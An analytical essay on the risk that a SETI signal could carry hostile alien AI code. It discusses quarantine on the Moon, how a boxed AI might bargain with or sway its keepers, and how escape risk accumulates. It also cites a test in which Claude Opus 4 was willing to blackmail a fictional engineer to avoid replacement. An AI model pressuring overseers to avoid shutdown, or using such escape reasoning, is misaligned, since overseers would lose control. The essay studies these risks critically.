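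Garrett is mainly concerned with false or premature interpretations, but the same incentives apply to running a program. A company could spend years trying to understand an alien AI, or it could switch the AI on and ask it questions. If it switched the AI on privately, outside experts couldn't object beforehand. Companies also have reasons for caution, including their own survival, so Garrett establishes that they are plausible competitors, but not how many would take the risk.

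Openness would make a war over access less likely, but it would also let more people run the program. Garrett points out that nobody can withdraw content once it has spread, and that people may have to decide whether to release it before they know what it does. But if Wright and colleagues are right about satellite dishes, secrecy might not keep the number of receivers small, and would mainly deprive other receivers of warnings about the program.

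### The computer on the Moon

Hippke and Learned start from the favourable case of a group that has the program to itself but still needs a safe way to run it. In their example, the senders say that they are friends and that their message contains a galactic library in the form of an AI, which will quickly learn the readers' language and answer questions. A small government team keeps the message private and builds an isolated computer on the Moon to run it. The team can use any safety device it likes, including remote-controlled fusion bombs.

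They first argue that the team could not study such a message on paper, because decompressing it by hand would take billions of steps. The team would need a computer, and even unpacking or typesetting the text on it might execute the sender's code.

The danger depends on what the code can reach. If the receivers simulate a very simple machine in software, the alien program can change only the symbols on the simulated tape. Minsky's universal machine has a table of just 28 entries, so experts could check every line of its simulator, which would be hopeless for a modern operating system. The alien program could still perform any computation, but its results would have to pass through a person or another piece of software before they affected the world. Such a machine is slow, however, and receivers who wanted useful answers from a large AI would be tempted to run it on faster, more complicated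 equipment that would be harder to check.

Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty. Their conclusion has some mathematical support. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some particular property, such as never producing a certain output. But experts can still prove such properties for individual programs. A lack of certainty is also a weak reason for alarm, since people run software every day without proof that it is safe.

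They also argue that someone would have to communicate with the AI for the experiment to bring any benefit, and that the AI could then bargain with its keepers or appeal to their sympathy. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power. That would seem a reasonable trade, but there would be no clear limit to the trades that followed. The keepers would also take home their own feelings about what they had heard. If news of the AI leaked, members of the public might campaign for its release on religious or philosophical grounds, and a democratic government might find it hard to refuse.

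Cooper supports this with an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which the AI was willing to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid replacement. The example shows that an AI may try to pressure the people who control it, even when nobody has designed it as a weapon. However, the scenario was artificial, and it does not show that the threat would have worked on a real person.

Hippke and Learned go too far when they describe even well-designed boxes as useless. A box that might eventually fail could still give the keepers time to learn about the program, and to destroy it if they saw signs of hostility. Their claim that the experiment needs a conversation is also too strong. The keepers could ask only for things they can check without trusting the source, such as mathematical proofs. But this would greatly reduce the benefits, and people who had just been offered a cure for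 cancer might not accept the restriction.

The isolation might also be faulty. Garrett told Cooper that researchers might be able to study a download in quarantine, disconnected from outside networks, but that some risk of a connection would probably always remain. In September 2026 Anthropic reported tests in which Claude models reached real computer systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. These tests are evidence that isolation can fail through ordinary human error.

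### Does a small risk always become a certainty?

Hippke and Learned end with a mathematical argument that if the AI has some chance of getting out in any single period, it will be free at some point. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent a year and never changes. The chance that the quarantine lasts a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of a release is about 63 per cent. After 500 years it is more than 99 per cent.

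Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had made the same argument about nuclear deterrence in 1985. *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* compared deterrence to Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. The chance of dying is about 17 per cent on the first pull of the trigger and 66.5 per cent within six pulls, and anyone who keeps playing is certain to die eventually. Hellman wrote that it makes no difference if the probability "varies with time".

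In fact it can make all the difference. If the chance of release is 1 per cent in the first year, 0.5 per cent in the second, 0.25 per cent in the third and so on, it never reaches zero. Yet the yearly chances add up to only 2 per cent, and the chance that the AI ever gets out is just under that. For a release to become certain, the sum of the yearly chances has to grow without limit. (Each year's figure here is the chance of a release in that year if none has happened before.)

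Even if a release is certain eventually, it may take so long that nobody needs to worry about it. If the chance is 1 per cent in the first year, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third, and so on, the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit, but extremely slowly. The chance of a release in the first thousand years is about 7 per cent, and it takes more than 10^29 years to reach 50 per cent.

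Whether the risk would fall like this depends on what the keepers do. They might learn more about the program, correct weaknesses in the quarantine and develop better tools for checking its output. But they might grow careless after several quiet years, and a useful program would attract more users with more requests. An AI that remembered its conversations would also learn about its keepers. If people kept running the program because they valued its answers, the risk seems more likely to stay steady or rise than to halve every year. Hippke and Learned's conclusion is therefore reasonable in that case, even though their general rule is wrong.

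The keepers could also end the experiment. Hellman thought that humanity could escape the risk of nuclear war only by reaching a state in which war was no longer possible, and erasing the program would have a similar effect. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a release and a 10 per cent chance that the keepers shut the program down for good. A shutdown is then ten times as likely as a release to come first, and the chance that the AI ever gets out is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. But if another copy existed, or the signal were still arriving, someone else could run the program again.

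A release would also do no great harm if the AI were friendly or not very capable. Hippke and Learned allow for both possibilities and consider the overall risk small enough that they advise reading the message.

Their example, however, has only one computer and one team. If ten companies or governments each kept a copy running, with a 1 per cent chance of release each year, they would take that risk 1,000 times in a century. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one release would be 99.996 per cent, the same as for the 1,000 groups deciding whether to run the program. The failures might not be independent, since the teams could share designs and learn from one another's mistakes. But competitors trying to exploit the message first would have little reason to share designs or report their mistakes, and the AI would need to get past only the weakest of the ten quarantines.

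## Messages that copy themselves, and when an attacker would send one

If an alien AI got free, Turchin expects it would use Earth mainly to retransmit the message, as in Moravec's scenario. He argues that such self-copying messages would come to dominate the signals in the universe, even if nearly all civilisations were peaceful.

### One infected civilisation against ten million healthy ones

In a working draft, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, Turchin imagines a million harmless viruses and one dangerous one getting into a body. Soon there are trillions of copies of the dangerous virus and still only a million harmless ones. In the same way, a single civilisation among billions could fill the sky with hostile messages. It might even do so by accident, if it sent out a program meant only to study other planets and report back, and a fault made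 the program copy itself without limit.

Turchin also estimates how much more an infected civilisation would transmit than a healthy one. Humans spend less than $1 million on METI, or about one hundred-millionth of their resources. An infected civilisation would give transmission the priority that living things give to reproduction, which takes tens of per cent of their energy, according to the draft. At 10 per cent, it would transmit ten million times as much as a healthy civilisation (0.1 divided by 0.00000001). In a galaxy with ten million healthy civilisations and one infected one, a listener would be as likely to hear from the infected one as from all the others combined. In Turchin's early version, the ratio was one million because it was based on what humans spend on listening, not transmitting.

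The figure assumes that other healthy civilisations care as little about transmitting as we do, but we are the only example. A few enthusiastic broadcasters would change the result completely. If one healthy civilisation in 10,000 spent a tenth of its resources on friendly broadcasts, like the Capellans in *The Listeners*, there would be 1,000 of these among ten million healthy civilisations. Together they would transmit 1,000 times as much as the infected one.

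The ratio could also be far too low, because it compares shares of resources, not total amounts. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. An AI that had surrounded its star with collectors could drown out the signals of a vast number of civilisations like ours.

So the figure of ten million is not very reliable. Turchin's point about copying is stronger, because each infected civilisation can infect others, while friendly enthusiasts don't turn their listeners into more enthusiasts. But selection favours any message that gets copied, and a message can ask for copies without doing any harm. Turchin repeats a joke of Moravec's about a message that tells its receivers to broadcast it in ten thousand directions at ten million watts, "Or else." Turchin also gives the example of a warning that a physics experiment could destroy the universe, with a request to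 pass it on.

Turchin replies that the most successful messages would be harmful anyway. A program that spared the inhabitants might build its transmitter beyond the orbit of Pluto. Its signal would be weaker than that of a program that used the whole solar system, and the inhabitants might one day destroy the transmitter. This is a good reason to expect harmful programs to have the most powerful transmitters. It is less clear that they would also persuade the most recipients, since a harmless request can succeed without deceiving or defeating anyone.

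### When an infection spreads

Copying leads to growth only if each infected civilisation infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists use the same rule for diseases. Suppose that an infected civilisation's signal reaches 200 others at a time when they could run the program. If 10 per cent of them notice it, 20 per cent of those run the program, and the AI escapes in half of those cases, the average number of new infections is:

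200 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2

The number then doubles each round, and the tenth round adds 1,024 infected civilisations. If greater caution reduces the share that run the program from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the average falls to 0.5. The original attacker then causes an average of one infection in total (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on), and the infection dies out even though some civilisations still run the program.

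Turchin writes that it is enough to begin a SETI attack just once. This is too strong even if each infected civilization infects more than one other on average, because the first few attempts might all fail. If the number of new infections varies at random around an average of 2, about one outbreak in five dies out. With an average of 1.1, about four in five die out.

The most doubtful figure in the example is the 200 civilisations. Turchin divides civilisations into naive ones, which have computers and radio telescopes but no powerful AI, and expert ones, which have an AI that can recognise the attack. He thinks the naive phase may last only a few decades, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the history of a planet as old as Earth. An attacker would therefore have to keep transmitting for a very long time, or reach an enormous number of planets, to find 200 naive civilisations.

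### Fifty cycles, and the wait between them

Selection can improve the messages only if there is time for many rounds of copying. Turchin supposes that civilisations are typically 100 million light-years apart and that the first appeared about 5 billion years ago. A signal would take 100 million years to travel from one civilisation to the next, so there has been time for about 50 steps, which Turchin considers enough for some selection.

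The figure of 50 cycles leaves out the wait for a new listener. A signal may reach a planet that has only bacteria, and the next infection can't happen until somebody there builds a radio telescope. If the average wait were 400 million years, each cycle would take 500 million years and there would be time for only ten. Turchin acknowledges elsewhere that waiting slows the spread, and says the attack works well only if new civilisations appear frequently.

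Even 50 generations would be few. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 50 in about 17 hours. The number of infections also could not double 50 times, because that would require about a million billion civilisations, and at Turchin's spacing a sphere with a radius of 5 billion light-years would hold only about half a million.

Evolution also needs variation. A sender can prevent nearly all random mutations by protecting the program with error-correcting codes, and a seed AI keeps its original goal by definition. The AI might still improve the messages by redesigning them. The copy on each captured planet would have a record of which bait had worked there, and could use it again. Over 50 generations, this could improve the messages much more than random mutation could, so Turchin may be right that later messages would be more dangerous than the first, at least to civilisations that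 resemble the earlier victims.

### What the sender might want

Once the copying has started, the original sender's aims hardly matter, but somebody has to have a reason to begin. Turchin lists several:

- studying the universe
- destroying possible competitors while they are young
- using up a resource before a rival can
- preparing a base for spacecraft that will arrive later
- achieving immortality by transmitting the contents of its people's minds
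- winning a quarrel between factions at home
- making a work of art, or something else that we would not understand

The working draft adds an AI whose makers carelessly asked it to calculate pi, a task that can use any amount of computing power. It also argues that expansion would serve many different goals, just as launching satellites helps humans study the Earth, photograph distant space and shoot down missiles. The variety of possible aims is therefore less of a problem for Turchin, since a sender with almost any large ambition might want more territory. It is harder to explain why the sender would try to get that territory with a message.

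### Racing a spacecraft

The alternative is a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that lands, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. Writers often call these von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann. A message travels at the speed of light and a probe travels more slowly, so a message sent at the same time always arrives first. Its lead depends on the probes' average speed over the whole journey, including time spent accelerating, braking and building copies.

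The table shows the signal's lead over the probes across 100 million light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. The last column compares the volumes of space that the probes and the signal have reached at any moment, if both left the same place at the same time.

| Speed of probes (fraction of light speed) | Signal's lead | Volume reached by probes, as a share of the signal's |
|---|---|---|
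| 0.1 | 900 million years | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 100 million years | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 25 million years | 51% |
| 0.9 | 11 million years | 73% |
| 0.99 | 1 million years | 97% |

Yudkowsky objected to the early version of the argument. He said a superintelligent AI could send probes at almost the speed of light, so it would have no reason to send messages. Turchin answered that nobody knows whether such speeds are possible. Dust would hit a fast probe with enormous energy, and the probe would have to slow down when it arrived. At 0.8 of light speed, probes would reach only about half the volume of space that a signal would in the same time, so Turchin called the signal twice as effective.

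But volume is the wrong measure, as Gwern, a commenter on Turchin's early version, had already pointed out. A signal can capture a planet only if an advanced civilisation there happens to be listening during a narrow window, while a probe can presumably use any system. If one system in a billion has naive listeners, a signal that reaches twice as many systems as probes do still captures far fewer.

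One of Turchin's three replies was that signals would still matter wherever information could travel and objects could not. That is true, but it restates the uncertainty about space travel. Another was that Yudkowsky's argument proves too much, because it would make every search for alien signals pointless. This is unconvincing because an attacker that wants to take over other planets has an obvious use for ships, but astronomers might also hear from civilisations that never leave home.

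The best reply was that an attacker doesn't need to capture every system. A swindler is satisfied if one target in a hundred pays, and a few captured planets in a distant galaxy could build fleets of their own. Another commenter pointed out that the sender can both transmit and send probes. One objection to doing both, raised in a further comment, was that any powerful civilisation in the probes' path would hear the hostile signal first and have time to prepare.

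An outpost could be valuable in a contest for territory. Suppose two rivals 1,000 million light-years apart start expanding at the same time, both at half the speed of light. They meet in the middle. Now suppose one of them also transmits, and its message captures a planet 600 million light-years away. By then, the other rival's ships are still 100 million light-years from the planet. Ships from the planet can go out to meet them, so the border ends up 650 million light-years from the transmitting rival's starting point instead of 500 million. The gain is large, but the attacker needs naive listeners in the right region at the right time.

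Sending the message 100 million light-years would not be difficult for somebody who controlled a star. According to the working draft, Carrigan's link used a 1,000-kilowatt transmitter to reach a receiver 50 light-years away. Delivering the same data rate over the longer distance would take about 4 trillion times the power. The beam would be 12,000 light-years wide when it arrived, so about 70 beams would cover a galaxy the size of ours. Together they would use less than a millionth of the Sun's output. The receivers would still need an Arecibo-sized dish and would have to find the right frequency.

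Ships are still better over short distances. Turchin thinks that message attacks become increasingly pointless over long distances too if probes can travel faster than about 0.8 of light speed. The journal article describes two situations that would favour a message. In one, AI never becomes very powerful, nobody can travel between the stars, and a galaxy has many civilisations trying to influence one another by radio. In the other, AI is powerful but ships reach only 0.1 to 0.5 of light speed, and civilisations that span whole galaxies are about 100 million light-years apart.

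### How often a signal would come first

Physicists and economists have modelled how fast-expanding civilisations would spread. Their models help to show how often anyone would be in a place that a sender's signal had reached but its ships had not, although the researchers were not studying hostile messages.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, concluded that a civilisation that had already spread among the stars could fairly easily launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe, using modest amounts of energy and resources. This weakens Turchin's argument that messages are attractive because they need far less energy and resources than ships, and it makes the absence of visitors harder to explain. According to a comment on the result in SciTechDaily, if intelligent life is rare, it must be much rarer than one civilisation per galaxy.

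Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, calculated how many expanding civilisations we should expect to see that have not yet reached us. Their signals could be arriving now. Olson assumed that humanity appeared at a typical time for civilisations in untouched galaxies, and from this worked out how common expanding civilisations could be. The table gives the results for Olson's baseline model, with a second column for the case where humanity appeared two standard deviations later than average.

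| Speed of expansion (fraction of light speed) | Expected number visible | If humanity is unusually late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | 1,700 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 0.066 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.61 |

The expected number of visible expanders falls quickly as their speed rises, for two reasons. Fast expanders must be very rare, or they would have filled the universe before humans appeared. And if one had started anywhere in a large part of the region we can see, its ships would already be here. In the baseline model, if expanders travel at half the speed of light, the expected number visible is 0.24, which gives about a 21 per cent chance that at least one is visible. At 0.9 of light speed, the chance is about 1.3 per cent. Any visible ones would be extremely far away, typically a billion light-years or more in the slow cases.

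Hanson, Martin and colleagues built a similar model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). It describes what they call grabby aliens, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. Many stars will last hundreds of times longer than the Sun, so humans have appeared very early. Hanson and colleagues think grabby aliens would explain this, because they would occupy the universe before later civilisations could arise. They estimate that grabby aliens control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe by now, and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

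We see no such regions in the sky, and Hanson and colleagues infer from this that the aliens expand at more than half the speed of light. In one of their scenarios with expansion at exactly half light speed, more than three-quarters of new civilisations can already see an alien region when they arise. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit the empty sky very badly. This is a problem for Turchin's second situation, which needs ships that travel at 0.1 to 0.5 of light speed. Olson's baseline model, however, gives a 79 per cent chance of seeing nobody if expansion is at half light speed. The models make different assumptions about how the birth rate of civilisations changes over time, which astronomers can't yet measure.

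The lead would still be long by human standards. If a civilisation a billion light-years away had ships that travelled at three-quarters of light speed, its signals could reach us up to 333 million years before its ships. Fast expansion reduces the chance that we are in this gap, but if we are, it might last a very long time.

A message would also need someone to receive it. In Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate, there must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. If the true ratio is lower, an attacker sending messages to a galaxy like ours would probably never reach a listener, but probes could still use the galaxy's hundred billion stars. This estimate quantifies Gwern's objection.

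Turchin reaches a similar conclusion by starting from what a SETI attack requires. Many civilisations must build radio telescopes, but very few can go on to expand, or their ships would arrive before a distant attacker's message. The working draft suggests that perhaps one in 1,000 expands, which is too many to meet Hanson and colleagues' condition for our galaxy. Turchin infers that most of the others would have to destroy themselves. Receiving a SETI attack would therefore also be a bad sign for our own chances of survival.

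None of these models includes planets captured by message. If captures were common, ships would set out from new places far ahead of the original frontier, and the expansion would move at closer to the speed of light. We would then be even less likely to be in the gap.

### Why is the sky so quiet?

Turchin notes that selection should favour strong signals, because astronomers find them first and so copy them more often. We should then see many different signals from different sources, but Turchin admits that we do not.

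An infected star nearby would be hard to miss if anyone searched at the right frequency. Covering the whole sky with a billion of Carrigan's beams would take 10^15 watts. A star like the Sun that emitted a tenth of its output as radio would transmit with about 40 billion times that power. It could send data in every direction at Carrigan's rate to receivers up to about 10 million light-years away, well beyond the Andromeda Galaxy. Anywhere in our galaxy, its signal would be at least 10,000 times stronger than that rate requires. Such a star could still be transmitting in the unsearched part of the radio band, but an attacker would have strong reason to choose the frequencies astronomers prefer.

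Turchin imagines a civilisation that dims chosen stars so that its galaxy displays a picture, but Galaxy Zoo volunteers have made some 50 million classifications of galaxies without reporting any geometric patterns. He also concludes from the lack of large engineering works in nearby galaxies that the most advanced civilisations must be more than 10 to 100 million light-years apart. Such distances leave less time for copying. If the typical distance is a billion light-years, only five copying cycles fit into 5 billion years, even without any waiting.

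The selection effect that hides fast-expanding civilisations does not hide signals nearly as well. We could not have evolved on a planet that probes had already taken apart, so we should not be surprised to see no probes. But a SETI attack cannot affect a planet until somebody there builds a radio telescope. Hostile signals could have been reaching Earth for a billion years without affecting human evolution, and astronomers would have found them as soon as they looked.

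Turchin offers several other explanations for the silence. Attackers may transmit weakly to look like young, harmless civilisations. This conflicts with the selection argument, because weak transmitters should lose to strong ones, unless strong signals frighten off so many receivers that they spread less well. Engineering on this scale may be too difficult, or advanced civilisations may prefer to hide from one another. Either would explain the silence, but only because there would be far fewer attackers. Turchin's last suggestion is that we will find the signal soon.

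Advanced machines might also spread without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that an empty-looking sky is weak evidence against expansion if the machines have little visible effect on their surroundings. This is a fair point, and it limits what astronomers can infer from the absence of giant engineering projects. But it doesn't support the selection argument, because a machine has to attract other civilisations' attention to infect them.

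An example with invented numbers shows how much the silence could matter. Suppose that before anyone had searched, self-copying messages seemed as likely to be widespread as not. The chance of having found nothing by now would be 20 per cent if they were widespread and 95 per cent if they were not. After a silent search, the chance that they are widespread falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. Finding nothing at new frequencies would lower it further.

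The silence is much less useful for deciding how to treat a message if one arrives. It is evidence against friendly broadcasters as well as hostile ones, so it does not show which would be more common among the few senders that could still exist. Turchin's argument is still a good reason to be suspicious of any message containing a request to build a transmitter.

### If the attacker comes from Earth

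The first sender could be a hostile species, or an AI that a peaceful civilisation had lost control of. Turchin noted in his early version that Earth could become a source of such messages. James Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, propose that humans should transmit a warning while they still control their transmitters. The warning would advise other civilisations not to run or build anything described in a message from Earth until they had somehow verified that no malicious AI was in charge here.

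They think the warning might also protect people on Earth, because an AI considering a takeover would expect to gain less from it if other civilisations were on their guard. The message could also ask those civilisations to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which would give the AI a reason to spare us. The AI could not be sure that nobody was listening until enough time had passed for a reply to arrive, which would take millions of years from a distant galaxy.

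The warning could give a distant civilisation a lot of time. The Andromeda Galaxy, for example, is 2.5 million light-years away. If its inhabitants refused to run the AI's program, the AI would have to send ships, which at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning.

One reader of Miller and Turchin's proposal objected that only civilisations in the brief naive phase would benefit, and that the chance of reaching one was close to zero. Miller and Turchin's side replied that the cost was tiny and the possible benefit enormous. Another reader suggested that the warning might give aliens the idea of building an AI, and a third that it would make an AI on Earth expand faster. Miller and Turchin mention two other drawbacks: aliens might distrust everything we sent later, even if our AI turned out well, and the proposal might make people who worry about AI safety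 look strange.

Carrigan's link gives a rough estimate of what it would take to reach Andromeda, which one reader asked about. Suppose that at 50 light-years its signal is as strong as the noise in a band 100,000 hertz wide. At 2.5 million light-years the signal is 2.5 billion times weaker, and Shannon's formula allows about one bit every five hours. A bare warning of 1,000 bits would take some 200 days, and a message that taught its own language, such as CosmicOS, would take more than 300 years. The beam would cover a patch of Andromeda only about 300 light-years across. A receiver with a thousand times Arecibo's collecting area could cut the 300 years to about four months, but a civilisation able to build one may well be past the naive phase.

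Miller and Turchin prefer to send warnings to distant stars, even though nearby ones would be far easier to reach. They argue that any aliens close to us probably know about our situation already, and that a warning gains more time over a longer distance. An AI that had taken over the solar system could also transmit with far more power than the humans who had tried to warn against it, so many civilisations would be able to receive the attack but not the warning.

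## Estimates of the risk and the case for listening

Most people who have written about the danger describe its size in words such as "small" or "legitimate" rather than numbers. In 2022 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, put the chance that passive SETI will cause human extinction within the next 1,000 years at about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and ranked it among the more credible threats to human survival apart from AI. Barnett called the estimate "highly non-robust", meaning that modest changes in the assumptions could change it a great deal.

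### How Barnett reached the figure

Barnett starts from Hanson and colleagues' model of expanding civilisations. Quiet civilisations could be common only if very few of them ever began to expand, and Barnett finds that hard to justify. The first aliens we encounter should therefore be expanders. They are unlikely to physically reach Earth within 1,000 years, because Earth would have to lie almost exactly at the edge of a territory that has been growing for millions of years. We are much more likely to be in the shell of space that their signals have reached but their ships have not.

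Faster ships make this shell thinner, but Barnett thinks that even a civilisation with ships travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would find it worth broadcasting to capture young civilisations within it.

There are two main arguments against the danger. The first is that ships may travel so close to the speed of light that the shell is almost empty. In reply, Barnett cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who doubts that anyone understands physics well enough to be 90 per cent confident of such speeds. The second is that if we were in a shell, we should have noticed something by now, because a civilisation with a galaxy's resources could easily build a beacon visible across the universe. Barnett suggests that senders might hide their message from civilisations not yet ready for it. For example, if astronomers had decoded an alien program in 1932, no computer could have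 run it, and people would have had decades to work out its purpose. Barnett admits that this reply is hard to believe.

The calculation itself has only two inputs. Barnett gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the arguments against the danger is right and the risk is minimal. If they all fail, Barnett gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that SETI causes extinction within 1,000 years. Multiplying the remaining 1 per cent by each end of that range gives the result:

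0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

Barnett's 10 to 20 per cent has to cover the chances that a sender is hostile, that people run its program and that the program escapes, because this calculation has no separate figures for them. The calculation also does not use the sizes of the shells.

The first input has the greatest influence on the result, as the table shows. The second stays at 10 to 20 per cent throughout.

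| Chance that an argument against the danger is right | Risk of extinction in 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 to 2% |
| 95% | 0.5 to 1% |
| 99% (Barnett) | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 to 0.02% |

Few people could say whether they were 99 or 99.9 per cent sure of something like this, but the difference changes the answer tenfold. If the two arguments are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 99 per cent. But both assume that very old civilisations can do engineering on an enormous scale. They could fail together if that assumption is wrong, so the combined figure would be closer to 90 per cent.

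The second input looks too high. Even if the arguments against the danger failed and hostile signals could be reaching us, there might be no sender, or no one able to decode the message. The probabilities of the six conditions for a SETI attack would have to average about 73 per cent to give a product of 15 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the product is about 1.6 per cent, and Barnett's total falls to about 0.016 per cent.

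The risk also looks larger over 1,000 years than it would over a lifetime. Spread evenly, it comes to one or two chances in a million per year. At that rate, the total would be 0.005 to 0.01 per cent if the danger ended after 50 years because humanity had left Turchin's naive phase.

A later video script, for which Barnett wrote the first draft, says only that the probability of extinction in this way is small.

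### A much lower estimate

One reader of Barnett's analysis thought the danger was only "trillionths of a percent plausible". The reader gave a message not aimed at Earth no chance at all, and listed these rough guesses for one that was:

| Obstacle | Chance of overcoming it |
|---|---|
| Conveying any meaning to us | 1% |
| Working on our computer systems | 10% |
| Arriving without fatal errors | 1% |
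| Having enough computing power to run | 1% |
| Fitting into the transmission | 100% |
| Getting past human precautions | 10% |

These multiply to 1 in 100 million. A trillionth of a per cent is a million times smaller, so the reader's two figures are consistent only if the chance that somebody is aiming such a message at us is about one in a million.

The first three guesses seem much too low for a Trojan horse message that describes its own computer and repeats itself. Raising each to 50 per cent and leaving the others unchanged increases the product to 1 in 8,000. The objection about computing power is stronger, since few groups could run an AI that needed a data centre.

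Another reader complained that singling out SETI was unfair, because astronomers studying natural objects might find the message first. This is a good reason to doubt that stopping SETI would remove the danger, but it does not make the danger smaller.

### Judgements without numbers

Turchin argues that if SETI ever succeeds, there is a significant chance that the signal will carry an alien AI. But the conditions for an attack are unlikely to occur together, so Turchin concludes that the risk "may be regarded as minor", even though the result could be human extinction. The two claims are consistent because SETI may well never find anything. Turchin adds that even if Earth is probably the only inhabited planet in the visible universe, the small chance that there are others is what matters for judging the risk.

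Hippke and Learned advise reading any message, despite their doubts about quarantine, because they consider the potential benefit very large. They suspect that a friendly message may be much more likely than a hostile one. They estimate neither the risk nor the benefit, so their conclusion is a judgement about which is larger.

In January 2026 Garrett told Cooper that the concern about a harmful download was "legitimate". Cooper added that a legitimate concern should not override everything else, and compared SETI to crossing a road, which carries a small risk but is not dangerous for people who take care. The comparison is not very reassuring, because we know roughly how often cars hit pedestrians, and a careless pedestrian does not endanger everyone else on Earth.

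The two scientists whom io9 interviewed disagreed mainly about how worried to be. Andrew Siemion thought the chance of accidentally receiving a virus was extraordinarily low. He accepted that a Trojan horse was possible, but doubted that humanity would blindly follow alien blueprints. He expected trust between humans and aliens to develop slowly, perhaps over many millennia, just as trust between human cultures has taken decades and centuries. That caution would be sensible, but a single impatient group could run an alien program in the first year.

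Milan Ćirković expected any alien attack to come as information, not spaceships. He thought the most likely alien virus was one that had evolved by itself in the network of an advanced civilisation that might no longer exist. If so, the argument that old civilisations are peaceful would offer little reassurance, because the virus would not reflect that civilisation's intentions. Seth Shostak told Turchin that he knew about the risks of passive SETI but did not consider them serious.

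Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, sorted possible encounters into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. The harmful group is the largest, ranging from invasion to a message that persuades people to build a dangerous device. But Baum and colleagues warn that the number of harmful scenarios does not indicate how likely harm is, and they give no probabilities. In an extract from his book *Reinventing SETI*, published by Gizmodo, John Gertz makes the same point more bluntly by leaving a blank space where he says he will present all the hard evidence on whether aliens are friendly.

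### What a message could be worth

Even a beacon would show that we are not alone. Baum and colleagues compare this discovery with the Copernican revolution, which changed how people thought without radically changing how countries dealt with one another. It might also show something about our own future. Robin Hanson uses the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so rare for a lifeless planet to produce a civilisation that spreads across the stars. If we found that civilisations on many planets had developed radio, the main obstacle would probably come after that stage, and so might still lie ahead of us. That would be bad news, but it could help people decide which dangers to work on.

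A longer message might contain a library. In the 1980 television series *Cosmos*, Carl Sagan popularised the idea of an "Encyclopaedia Galactica" that would hold everything a civilisation knew and perhaps the knowledge of many other worlds. Garrett suggests that aliens might send a large language model, and that we could learn a lot about their world from it. Baum and colleagues think that advanced aliens might help with hunger, poverty and disease. They expect alien physics and chemistry to apply here, but are less confident that aliens could advise us on social problems.

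Friendly senders might also warn us. Baum and colleagues mention Sagan's suggestion that a first message could explain how to avoid technological catastrophe. In Turchin's example, the aliens tell us not to experiment with a certain particle because it could destroy the planet. Turchin notes that this could be a lie to deprive us of a technology. But giving up one line of research for a while would usually do much less harm than ignoring a true warning, and physicists could look for the danger in their theories without doing the experiment. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes sending such a warning, which shows that at least some humans would like to do so.

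Few of these benefits require anyone to run an alien program. People can confirm a detection, read a warning or study a library of text and pictures without running one. Hippke and Learned weigh the whole benefit of a message against the whole risk, but recipients could get much of the benefit while taking only part of the risk.

Hippke and Learned also say that humans should never transmit code. They recommend sending a plain-text encyclopedia, pictures and music, in formats that need no advanced computer. A considerate alien who reasoned the same way would leave out programs too, so a program in a message would be some evidence that the sender was unfriendly. The evidence would be weak, because a friendly sender might include a program to save transmission time, or because it thought a language model was the best way to answer questions.

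### The case for running it anyway

The strongest reason to run an alien AI would be that humanity was about to die without it. Turchin imagines friendly senders who want to help young civilisations, knowing that most destroy themselves. Suppose we have only a 1 per cent chance of survival, and a message contains an AI with a 50 per cent chance of saving us and a 50 per cent chance of killing us. Running it would raise our chance of survival from 1 to 50 per cent.

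The arithmetic is right. If the AI is certain either to save us or to kill us, we should run it whenever it is more likely to be friendly than we are to survive without it. If a civilisation had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving on its own, even an AI that was 2 per cent likely to be friendly would double its chance of survival. But if it had an 80 per cent chance, running Turchin's fifty-fifty AI would reduce that to 50 per cent.

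But Turchin gives no evidence for the 50 per cent. Two possible outcomes need not be equally likely, and the figure fits badly with Turchin's own argument that hostile messages would outnumber friendly ones. With ten hostile messages for every friendly one, the chance of rescue would be about 9 per cent, still nine times the 1 per cent chance of surviving without running the AI. With 1,000, it would be about 0.1 per cent, so running the AI would cut the chance of survival to a tenth.

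The 1 per cent estimate is just as important, and people could easily get it wrong in a crisis. If they believed that their chance of survival was 1 per cent when it was really 80 per cent, they would accept the fifty-fifty gamble and reduce that chance by 30 percentage points. The example also assumes that they have to decide now. If the catastrophe were decades away, they could study the message first and run the program only as a last resort.

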